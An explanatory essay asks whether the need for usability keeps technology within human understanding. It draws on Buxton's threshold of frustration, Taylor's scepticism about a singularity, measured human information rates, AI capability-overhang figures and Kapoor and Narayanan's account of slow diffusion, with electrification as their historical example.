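# Does the need for usability keep technology within human understanding?

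## What it means to use a technology and to understand it

Writers on the future of technology disagree about whether it can advance far beyond human understanding. Some think it cannot, because a technology that nobody can use changes nothing. Others reply that people already use many things they do not understand, and expect artificial intelligence (AI) to add many more. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which has several meanings, as the example of an ordinary car shows.

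A driver can operate a car without knowing how to repair it. When it breaks down, a mechanic finds the fault and replaces a part. But the mechanic probably could not explain the chip that times the ignition or the chemistry that lets a tyre keep its grip in the heat, and nobody could explain everything in the car. According to Toyota Times, the carmaker's own news site, a car has some 30,000 parts, counting every screw. Toyota counts 60,000 parts suppliers for the vehicles it builds in Japan. Its workers fit only about 3,000 parts to each car on the assembly line, so many of the others presumably arrive inside larger units, and the people who attach those units need not know what is in them.

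### Three kinds of knowledge

A driver has operating knowledge, which means knowing what to do with a technology to get a result. This knowledge can be excellent without including any explanation of how the technology works. A taxi driver with thirty years of experience may not know what a differential does.

The mechanic has some explanatory understanding, which means knowing how and why a technology or a result works, well enough to predict what it will do, repair it or adapt it. Many philosophers treat understanding as this kind of ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses mechanics as its example. Someone who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. Knowing a fact about the engine does not give someone this ability. A driver who is told that the alternator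 has failed knows what is wrong, but may not realize that the headlights will soon dim.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations. The other computes it from Newton's laws, as half of *g* times the square of the time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On an imaginary test, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. The table is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants answers to those test questions. But it is useless for a time that nobody recorded, or on the Moon, where the formula needs only a different value of *g*. Chen and colleagues do not say which program understands better, because that depends on whether understanding consists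 in what a system has inside it or in what it can do. For technology, the practical test of understanding is what people can still do once conditions change, so good results alone are weak evidence of it.

A person's own sense of understanding is also weak evidence. People often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle forward, when they are badly mistaken; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes both examples from the psychologist Frank Keil. Explanatory understanding may also be harder to pass on than a simple fact. One person can just tell another which pedal is the brake, but a teacher who explains how Type II diabetes works can't be sure that the students will see how the pieces connect. Some philosophers, however, think a listener with the right background can take in an explanation about as directly as the time of a train.

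Nobody has explanatory understanding of the whole car, but the carmaker and its suppliers have most of it between them. This is collective understanding, meaning explanatory understanding spread over a group in which no member has all of it. In the best-known example, *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) claimed that no single person on earth knows how to make a pencil, because the know-how is spread among graphite miners in Ceylon, loggers on the American west coast, chemists, and millions of others. Read included even the people who grow the loggers' coffee and expected readers to object. The objection is reasonable, because a chemist could explain why a pencil leaves a mark without knowing anything about coffee. The claim that nobody could make a pencil alone is therefore weaker than the claim that nobody understands one.

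IEEE Spectrum's *Who can hold 2 billion transistors in his head at once* describes a young engineer with a prototype built around a chip of more than 2 billion transistors. The engineer used blocks of circuitry that other people had designed, and design software containing rules from many engineers' years of experience, "intricacies none of them know except collectively". The interface makes this possible. It is a simplified surface that lets a person act on a system without seeing its inner workings. Each specialist works on one layer and takes the layers above and below on trust.

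Philosophers disagree about whether a group can literally understand something. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, argues that it can, even if no single member does. One of the motivating cases is the USS Palau, a ship whose crew brought it safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, though nobody on the bridge could have done so alone. Understanding seems to require somebody to grasp how the reasons fit together, so if no member does, it is hard to say where the grasping happens. Boyd locates it in the way the members depend on one another. Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, regard talk of group understanding as loose but convenient, at least for whole scientific fields. On their account, to say that neuroscientists as a community understand something means that one or more neuroscientists understand it, partly thanks to the community, and have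 communicated it by the community's norms. Applied to cars, that account would let us say that a community understands the brakes and the battery separately, but not the car as a whole, because no individual understands all of it.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) says a group has collective understanding when its members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing all this as people join and leave. A database that holds the answer is not enough. By this definition, a society could keep every manual for a technology and still lose its understanding of it, if the people who could apply the manuals to a real fault had retired.

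### What "outrunning human understanding" can mean

Depending on whose understanding is at issue, the claim that technology outruns it can be a commonplace or a startling prediction.

To say that a technology is beyond human understanding may mean only that most of its users don't understand it. This is true of cars, telephones and most medicines, and it troubles few people. An essay in Nautilus attributes cars, freeways and the journey to the Moon to the sharing of knowledge across a community, and adds that most of what any one person knows remains superficial.

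Calling a technology incomprehensible may also mean that no single expert can understand all of it, as is true of the car and the chip. This is not new either. In *Singularity, Schmingularity*, Taylor (2006) doubts that technology will become incomprehensible, but grants that nobody can now master the details of modern life as an exceptional person could in the Renaissance.

The strong claim is that some technology could be beyond the understanding of all people together, even with plenty of time and whatever help they can get, including explanations from AI systems. Specialisation would not help, because no set of specialists could understand the pieces and join them up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If it would not, some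 gaps between minds do not close with time. This is an analogy, and the two sides disagree about whether advanced AI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

A delay in understanding can look like a gap of this kind. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts that its AI had generated, together with supporting proof files. Zhu and colleagues point out that AI can increasingly produce and check such results without any person understanding them. A proof like this may well be beyond everyone's understanding on the day it appears, but mathematicians might still come to understand it after five years of work, perhaps with an AI system to answer their questions. The dispute is mainly about whether anything would still be beyond understanding after such an effort, and whether people would be given the time to make it.

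### Invention, use and the singularity

An argument can also show that one kind of progress is limited without showing that another is. The pace of invention is how fast new, working designs and discoveries appear. The pace of use is how fast people adopt them. It depends on diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through a society, together with the changes in work, law and habit that this requires.

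Suppose a laboratory's AI designed a thousand good new materials in a week, and manufacturers adopted two of them over the next ten years. Invention would be much faster than adoption. An argument about how much novelty people will tolerate explains the slow adoption but has no bearing on the pace of invention. Vinge saw this possibility, writing that without superhuman intelligence, progress would end in "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The two rates do affect each other, since sales pay for research and customers find faults. But the link is weaker when the inventor is also the user. A company can use its own AI to develop its next one without waiting for the public to adopt it.

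These distinctions matter because the argument from usability arose mostly as an objection to the forecast of a singularity, a supposed point after which technological change is too fast or too strange for people to follow or predict. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. A colleague recalled him speaking in the 1950s of accelerating progress and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge tied the idea to machines more intelligent than people and called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

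Technology can be too fast for people to keep up with or too strange for them to understand, and writers do not always say which they mean. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, leans towards speed. His *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) describes AI that accelerates science until people find it hard to keep up, and argues that 2026 brought convincing evidence that this has started. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that Altman had already made that claim in July. If speed is the only problem, people face a growing backlog, but they could understand every item in it if the flow stopped. Vinge's dog could not understand however much time it had. So someone could accept Clark's claim in full and still deny that anything will be permanently beyond human understanding.

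### How engineers train a neural network

Most of the AI systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, the computer runs through an enormous quantity of text and scores each prediction against the word that really came next. For example, if the network gives "Paris" a probability of 1% after "The capital of France is", the usual error score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The computer uses calculus to work out whether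 slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much, then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more text a vast number of times. Developers usually add further rounds in which people or automatic checks grade whole answers, and the computer adjusts the weights in a similar way to make well-graded answers more likely. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so its makers can know every step of the training and still be unable to say why it gives a particular answer.

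### The positions

Buxton (2001), in *Less is More (More or Less)*, and Taylor hold that people can cope with only so much complexity, so technology must stay within their reach to have much effect. A related view is that even a technology everyone finds easy to use spreads only as fast as firms, laws and habits can change around it. Both views conflict with the argument of the statistician I. J. Good, and later of Vinge, that machines able to design better machines could continue progress without waiting for people to keep up. Other critics argue that trained neural networks already do useful work in ways that nobody can fully explain.

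## The argument that technology must stay usable

Usability is how far people can get what they want from a technology with an amount of effort they will accept. Buxton, a computer systems designer, thought the computers of 2001 had too little of it. The Xerox Star, a workstation released in 1981, already had windows, icons and a mouse. Chips improved enormously over the next twenty years, but someone who fell asleep at a Macintosh in 1984 could have woken up in 2001 and used a new PC without much trouble. Buxton meant this as a criticism. Engineers had made computers smaller, faster and cheaper, but had given far less thought to who would use them and what for.

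Buxton explains the problem with three curves. The first is Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. The second is what Buxton calls Buxton's Law, that the functions technology promises grow in proportion to the number of transistors. The third, "God's Law", is flat because human capacity is limited and does not grow. People's neurons fire no faster than they used to, and people learn and think no faster either. The rising curve of functions eventually crosses the flat one at what Buxton calls the threshold of frustration, the level of complexity above which people do not use a function. A function above the threshold "does not exist in human terms", even if the manufacturer can demonstrate it, and even if the customer bought the product to get it.

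Some people do use such functions every day. Buxton answered this objection in a footnote, arguing that every transaction has a cost and that a shop whose prices are too high will fail even though a few people can afford them. His claim is therefore about what most people will bother to do. Verou, in *In the economy of user effort, be a bargain, not a scam*, similarly treats effort as a currency, which people spend more freely when they badly want the result. A professional photographer may spend a month learning an editing program that a parent with one picture to crop gives up on in two minutes. The threshold therefore rises with the reward, although Buxton draws it as a flat line.

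Buxton was criticising design, not predicting that technology would stay within human reach. The curves contain no measurements. He treated the growth of technology as certain and said that designers could do much better with it. He proposed replacing the all-purpose computer with many specialised devices that cooperate over a network. When the phone rings in a moving car, for example, it could signal the stereo to turn the music down, and the driver would only have to say "answer".

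In a later talk, *Avoiding the Big Crash*, Buxton warned that products that are each simple and delightful can together become unmanageable, and that the industry would stall unless designers changed their approach. *The Buxton test*, a blog post about another of these talks, reports his proposed rule that each new product should make the others less complex to use and more valuable. Such a rule would be unnecessary if technology were bound to stay usable.

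### From bad design to the singularity

In *Singularity, Schmingularity*, the programmer Ian Lance Taylor predicted that even true artificial intelligence would probably not bring a singularity, because people can handle only so much complexity. Taylor argued that people resist what they cannot understand or what threatens their interests, and adopt new things widely only once these have become familiar. Taylor also denied that progress was accelerating at all, since railways, electric light, the car and vaccines changed daily life more than computers have. True AI was the only invention Taylor could imagine really speeding up progress, because people could copy it and direct it at a problem, but in 2006 it looked very far away.

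Taylor then explains why the complexity of modern life causes so little trouble, using a child's plastic swimming pool as an example. Somebody pumped the oil, somebody else moulded the plastic, probably in China, and a series of middlemen shipped the pool to a shop with an electronic cash register. Specialists spend careers on each of these steps, but Taylor only had to walk into the shop and pay. Programmers call this kind of simplification an abstraction, and Taylor expects people to keep inventing abstractions as fast as life gets more complicated.

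Years before ChatGPT, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, argued that the difficulty lies in communication between people and machines. People already struggle to get information across to one another, and Szabo thought the bottleneck between people and computers was far worse. Most human knowledge is nearly meaningless data to a computer, and people can't read most software output until somebody has reworked it. His evidence was that programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on converting data from one form to another, and little on the inner workings of programs. If he is right, a more intelligent machine does not help much by itself, because somebody still has to get the question in and the answer out.

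The same premises can support a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Exponential yet manageable*, the blogger carlosd holds that progress can accelerate forever without overwhelming anyone. Inventing something takes many orders of magnitude more effort than using it, so one person may work for years on an improvement that millions start using in moments. Customers don't have to learn anything new to use a faster parcel service or computer. Other changes take so little adjustment that people don't notice them, just as they climb an unfamiliar staircase without thinking about its height or colour. On this view, billions of people can adapt to thousands of changes a year, and may find renewing a driving licence more distressing. carlosd offers no measurements, and the argument depends on companies having to make their products easy to use. Buxton complained that companies had the same incentive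 for twenty years and mostly failed.

Harry Keller, science editor of ETC Journal, argued in March 2026 that technology will follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply, straightens out and then flattens. Keller gives three reasons. First, people can learn only so fast before they feel overwhelmed, which limits how fast society can absorb new technology. Second, new technologies cost more and more to develop and sell. Third, each technology probably has a physical limit, just as there is a limit to how many transistors fit in a given space. Only the first reason concerns usability, and it doesn't produce an S-curve, because somebody who learns ten new things every year progresses in a straight line that never flattens. Keller needs the physical limit to explain the flattening, and calls that part speculation.

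### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Combining them gives something like this:

1. A technology has effects only if somebody uses it.
2. People use only what they can operate at a cost in effort they will accept.
3. The capacity that people can spend on operating things is roughly fixed.
4. So any technology that has large effects must stay within what people can operate.

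The conclusion is plausible for word processors and washing machines, but weaker for technologies that affect people who never operate them. A vaccine can protect patients who don't know how to administer it, and a few dozen trained people can launch a missile that changes the lives of millions. Buxton's failing shop is a good comparison for a product that needs many customers, but a weapon needs very few. Specialists will also put up with years of training if the reward is large enough. In such cases the argument shows only that some people must be able to operate the technology, and it doesn't show even this if AI systems can be the users.

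The argument also doesn't show that technology must stay *understood*, though many readers will take that from it. Its four steps concern operating knowledge, the driver's kind. Reaching the mechanic's explanatory understanding would take a fifth step, that nobody can operate a technology without understanding it. Buxton never asserts this, and the sources of the argument's best material mostly describe people getting along well without understanding. Buxton's model of good design is the water supply, which people notice only when it breaks, and Buxton admits to not knowing which company provides it. Taylor's swimming pool and carlosd's staircases also count against the fifth step.

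### How fixed is human capacity?

Measurements support something close to God's Law. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects estimates of how much information people can act on per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist copies about two words, or ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits per second. Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in one of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, or nearly 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about five bits per second.

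Some measurements are higher than ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure of ten is contested and puts the part of thinking that handles one thing at a time in the tens of bits per second. The exact number hardly matters for the usability argument. If the true rate were 50 bits per second, five times Zheng and Meister's figure, Buxton's curves would still cross about three and a half years later, because a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows fivefold in that time.

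The measurements don't show how much a person can get done with ten bits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing another key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. It also points out that researchers have measured people working through an ordinary body and a fixed interface. The instruction "turn these receipts into a tax return" has 37 characters, so it carries about 37 bits and takes a good typist about four seconds. Typing it uses the same capacity whether it goes to a calculator, which can do nothing with it, or to a competent accountant, who starts a day's work.

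Zheng and Meister apply the same point to brain implants. Elon Musk has said that people need a faster connection to computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about ten bits per second, and that a telephone would do as well. For paralysed patients who can speak, they suggest a robot that guesses what its user is likely to want and needs only a couple of words to fetch a beer and hold it up to drink. On this account, Szabo's bottleneck is real but less of an obstacle than it looks, because the machine can do more with the little information it receives.

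### What happens when functions double every 18 months

Suppose a program has 100 functions, each of which takes an hour to learn, and its user is willing to spend 100 hours. At first the user can learn them all. If the number of functions doubles every 18 months, the program will have 1,600 after six years. In 100 hours the user can still learn only 100 of them, or about 6%, and by Buxton's standard the other 1,500 do not exist.

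The result depends on the hour. In general, if a user will spend effort *E*, each function costs effort *c* and there are *F* functions, then the share within reach is

*E* / (*c* × *F*), up to a maximum of 1.

Since *F* has grown 16-fold while *E* has stayed the same, the user can keep up only if *c* falls to a sixteenth of an hour, or just under four minutes. Designers would have to deliver 16 times as much per unit of effort every six years.

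That is a lot to ask, but Buxton gives a good precedent. Before ships carried accurate clocks, a navigator needed three hours of calculation to work out the ship's longitude. With a chronometer it took minutes. The chronometer was much more intricate than a pencil and a book of tables, but it took less effort to use, and the navigator did not need to know how its mechanism worked.

Taken literally, Buxton's Law also has an odd result. If the number of functions doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100,000-fold from 2001 to 2026. Had interfaces not improved, people would now be using about a thousandth of one per cent of what their devices offer. Perhaps some way of counting makes this true, but it would have to include everything a phone does to sharpen a photograph or keep a call connected as its owner walks down the street. Nobody has to choose or learn those functions, so they use up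 no human capacity, however fast they multiply. Some even free up capacity. Drivers of the Ford Model T adjusted the timing of the spark with a lever beside the steering wheel, and a chip now does that job.

People have a fixed capacity for deciding, specifying and checking things each day, which is a good reason to expect successful products to require little of each user. But that capacity doesn't limit how much happens inside a product, so the usability argument gives no reason to expect the internal workings to stay simple.

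### Do people resist what they cannot understand?

Taylor seems to make two conflicting claims, that people resist what they cannot understand and that abstractions let people use things of any complexity. If the first is true, it is strange that people buy plastic swimming pools, and stranger that nobody minds how little they know about the cash register. If the second is true, complexity does not obviously limit the pace of change.

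The easiest way to repair the argument is to read "understand" as "know how to handle". People would then be put off by unfamiliar controls, or by a product whose purpose they can't see. On this reading both halves of the essay can be true, because a good abstraction gives a strange mechanism a familiar interface. But the conclusion is weaker, because resistance would slow only the changes that people have to notice, and a company could replace everything behind a familiar screen overnight.

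Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report experiments that bear on the literal reading. They found that people with less factual knowledge of AI were mostly more willing to use it. Students who knew less were keener to use AI for their coursework, and in another study people who knew less reported more use of AI over the previous six months. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives whom the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The people who knew less were not more trusting, since they generally thought AI less capable and less ethical than the better-informed did, and feared it more. Tully and colleagues attribute the difference to a sense of magic, because a machine that writes a poem inspires more awe in someone who has no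 idea how it does it.

For tasks that do not seem to need distinctly human qualities, the pattern reversed, and better-informed people were more willing to use AI. So ignorance does not always attract people to a technology. But if lack of understanding caused resistance in general, as Taylor's sentence implies, the people who knew least about AI should have been the most reluctant for every kind of task. The weaker reading is still consistent with these results, since a chatbot's interface is a box to type in, which almost everyone had used before.

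### What natural language does to the threshold

Software that accepts typed or spoken requests in ordinary language seems to get around the threshold of frustration. In 2001 a user who wanted a chart had to know that the program could draw one, find the right menu and select the right cells, but now the user can ask for one. If users can reach any function in this way, adding more functions need not make them harder to find.

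ChatGPT's model menu shows how much that effort had mattered. Until August 2025, users chose from a list of models, some of which answered at once while others first worked through a problem at length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the list a "very confusing mess" (Fortune, 2025). With GPT-5, the company introduced a router, software that picks a model for each question. Altman soon announced that daily use of the slower "reasoning" models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the old list to get a better model. On any given day, 93% of Plus subscribers had not used a capability they were paying for, which is what Buxton described. The router came out along with a new model, so the rise may have had more than one cause. Many of the new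 users may not have known that they were using a reasoning model.

OpenAI has since given users back some of the choice. In 2026 it announced that GPT-5.6 came with a slider for subscribers, which sets how much thought goes into an answer, and a "Think" button for free users. Deciding how hard a question is takes less effort than remembering what several model names mean.

Asking in plain words still takes skill. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "gulf of envisioning" between what people intend and what they manage to write. They leave out important details and are disappointed by the answer. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in an early and admittedly rough estimate on the site UX Tigers, supposed that half the population could not write well enough to use ChatGPT well. Many of them seem to use it anyway. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability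 Overhang* (2026) counted more than 800 million weekly users in January. That count shows that people need very little skill to get something out of ChatGPT, but not how many can use it well, which is what Nielsen was estimating.

Programming is a harder test, because until recently most people could not do it at all. For a non-programmer in 2001, writing an app was about as far above the threshold as a function could be. In "vibe coding", a person describes the program they want, an AI system writes the code, and the person judges the result mainly by running it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) reports on a primary-school teacher who made an app this way in Romanian. The AI made significant mistakes, and the teacher, who was already good with software, had to write a specification, test the app and get the faults corrected, but the app worked in the end.

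The skills that vibe coding requires are unevenly spread. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) found that people do better at it if they write well and have done well in computer science. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, from complete non-coders to professional developers, and concluded that the practice opens up software creation "without equally distributing the expertise to evaluate it". Natural language has made it much easier to get a program but only somewhat easier to find out whether the program is any good. In the worked example, asking and checking are both part of *c*.

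OpenAI's usage figures show a gap between what its tools can do and what typical users do with them, which the company calls a "capability overhang". Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user, measured by the text the model generates while working out its answers. Among active users of the paid business version, 19% have never tried data analysis, 14% have never used reasoning and 12% have never used search.

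These functions seem to lie above Buxton's threshold, but the figures can't show why people don't use them. More than 80% of those business users have tried each one, so the difficulty is hardly prohibitive. Some of those who haven't may have no data to analyse. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that OpenAI talks of a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks a clear fit between its product and what people want. According to heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the company treats heavier use as if it were higher productivity, and would itself profit from heavier use. Buxton's threshold explains neglect by the effort a function takes, but people may also neglect a function because the reward is too small, as Evans's explanation implies.

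The gap in AI use between businesses is growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) compares the tenth of its business customers that use AI most with those in the middle. In January the heavy users got 2.6 times as much AI-generated text per active user. By June they got 8.3 times as much, though both groups had access to the same models. OpenAI ranks its customers again each month, so the heavy users in June may not be the same firms as in January. Much of the growth comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task of many steps after a single request. Each request may therefore set off more work without employees working harder at the interface, which is what people limited to ten bits per second should want.

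Individual skill probably explains only part of the difference between these firms. OpenAI reports that the heavy users more often connect agents to company data and set rules for what the agents may do and who reviews the result. In those firms, 21% of active users work each week with plugins, compared with 9% in typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. Plugins are add-ons that bundle instructions with access to company systems. Even if a lawyer can describe a task perfectly in one sentence, the agent can't read the client's files until someone at the firm allows it to.

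## The argument that people and institutions set the pace

Before a law firm lets an AI agent read its clients' files, it must decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes and what to tell the clients. A better interface will not settle these questions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that organizations across the economy will have to make adjustments like these, so the effects of AI will be spread over decades, however fast the technology improves.

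Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that it misled some readers and that "AI as Technology" would in some ways have been a better title. They claim that AI changes society when people put it to use, so people have many chances to influence what it does.

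### Four stages with different speeds

Kapoor and Narayanan call the development of new AI methods invention, and the development of products that use them innovation. Diffusion comes next, and they divide it into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples, measures and obstacles for each stage:

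| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
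| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The stages move at different speeds because they depend on different people. A laboratory can improve a model without anyone's permission, but a company that wants to sell a product has to make it reliable. For example, a travel-booking agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete only about 82% of ten-step bookings correctly if its errors are independent and it never corrects them, which would make it too unreliable for most travellers.

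Reliability may not always take long to achieve. In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests that much of the reliability problem could disappear at once when AI systems can notice and correct their own mistakes as well as people can. Narayanan accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely.

Adaptation can take much longer than building a product. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most rely on simple statistical models that are decades old.

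Safety is a major reason that adoption is slow. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input predicted sepsis well in the test data, but it came too late to warn anybody. Such errors are harder to find in a complicated model, so a lack of explanatory understanding slows adoption where safety is at stake, even if no law demands explanations.

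### Why slow use can hold back invention

Slow adoption can also delay the earlier stages, because developers learn from what happens when people use a product. Kapoor and Narayanan compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better experience to learn from. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them crash millions of times to find out what causes crashes.

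A rough calculation shows why waiting may be unavoidable. If a company wants to be 95% sure that its booking agent makes a disastrous mistake less than once in 10,000 trips, it needs about 30,000 trips in a row without a disaster. An agent with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would get through that many about 5% of the time. A faster computer would help only if simulated trips were realistic enough to replace real ones. Thirty thousand customers could supply the evidence in a day, but they would have to agree to be test subjects.

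Much of what an employee knows is also missing from the text that AI companies train on. An experienced office manager knows which supplier will rush an order and which form nobody reads, but has probably never written this down. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI developers will have to gather such knowledge separately in each industry.

### Electrification

Electric power is their main historical example. Thomas Edison opened a central generating station in New York in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity did little for measured productivity. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were also puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David imagined an observer in 1900 complaining that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were everywhere but did not show up in the productivity statistics.

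In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. Many other owners had steam- or water-powered plants that still worked, and they would have lost money by replacing them.

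The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, as a production line, and run one without turning all the others. They also had to learn, by experiment, new ways to supervise, hire and train workers. This arrangement spread in the 1920s, when productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points. David found that the rise was correlated with the installation of these motors. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* puts the whole delay at nearly half a century, counting from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s.

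Engineers understood electric motors well by 1900, so ignorance of how they worked does not explain the 40-year delay. Factory owners did not know how to organise a factory around them. A firm that buys AI today may be in the same position, but it does not have to put up a new building first. Since part of the delay came from the cost of replacing factories, 40 years is a poor estimate of how long AI will take.

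### How this differs from the argument from usability

A better interface can bring a product under Buxton's threshold of frustration, but the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe would remain even if everybody found AI effortless. A doctor may enjoy using a diagnostic program and still have to wait for the hospital, its insurer and the regulator to approve it.

The two arguments also concern limits on different things. Taylor expected people's limited appetite for complexity to restrain progress in general. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". In their argument, little restrains invention except developers' need for feedback from users. Their argument would still hold if laboratories accumulated Vinge's glut of unabsorbed technology, including methods that hardly anyone outside understood.

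So the argument is a reason to expect that people will have time to adjust to what AI does, but it does not guarantee that they will understand it. Narayanan does not expect a singularity, but he accepts the milder idea of a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully reason today. People in the 1760s could have prepared for an industrial world, but they could not have predicted electricity or computers. That horizon moved as people approached it, and those who eventually built power stations knew what they were building. The analogy does not show whether this will also be true of AI.

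### What the adoption figures show

In August 2024, according to a study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. But this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Kapoor and Narayanan put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are exactly a quarter of the shares of hours, so the estimate seems to be based on the assumption that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive. The gain was calculated, and nobody measured the extra output.

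Use has grown a great deal since then. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They took this as a sign that it had run out of curious early users. Many others seem to have followed, since OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users in January 2026, but that count includes people who use it once a week as well as people who use it all day.

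Figures for particular professions and firms give a better idea of how intensively people use AI, but they also have limits. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. OpenAI's comparison of its business customers shows that some firms use AI far more intensively than others, but it doesn't show what they gain from it.

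In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". National productivity figures give that view some support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Growth would probably be faster if AI were already transforming most American workplaces.

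The figure cannot isolate the effect of AI, however. AI might have contributed half a percentage point and everything else 1.6 points, or AI might have contributed nothing. The statistics can also miss intangible investment. A firm that spends a year reorganising its work around AI uses hours now but may not benefit until much later, and until then its productivity looks worse than it is. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports an estimate that this kind of investment in AI may have accounted for 0.55% of output that the US statistics missed in 2017.

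One year's productivity also cannot show what will happen next, as American manufacturers learned in the 1920s. It is an even weaker guide to invention, because a model that a laboratory has not released may be extremely capable and hardly affect national output.

### AI on devices people already own

The most obvious objection is that AI spreads faster than electricity did, because houses had to be wired for electricity but people already own the devices they need to use AI. The study of AI use in 2024 found that generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% within three years.

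Kapoor and Narayanan reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still need time to change how they work. The comparison with the PC also leaves out how many hours people spent on each technology and how expensive a PC was. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Instant deployment also makes the change feel much faster, because people must decide at once whether to use each new feature. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet.

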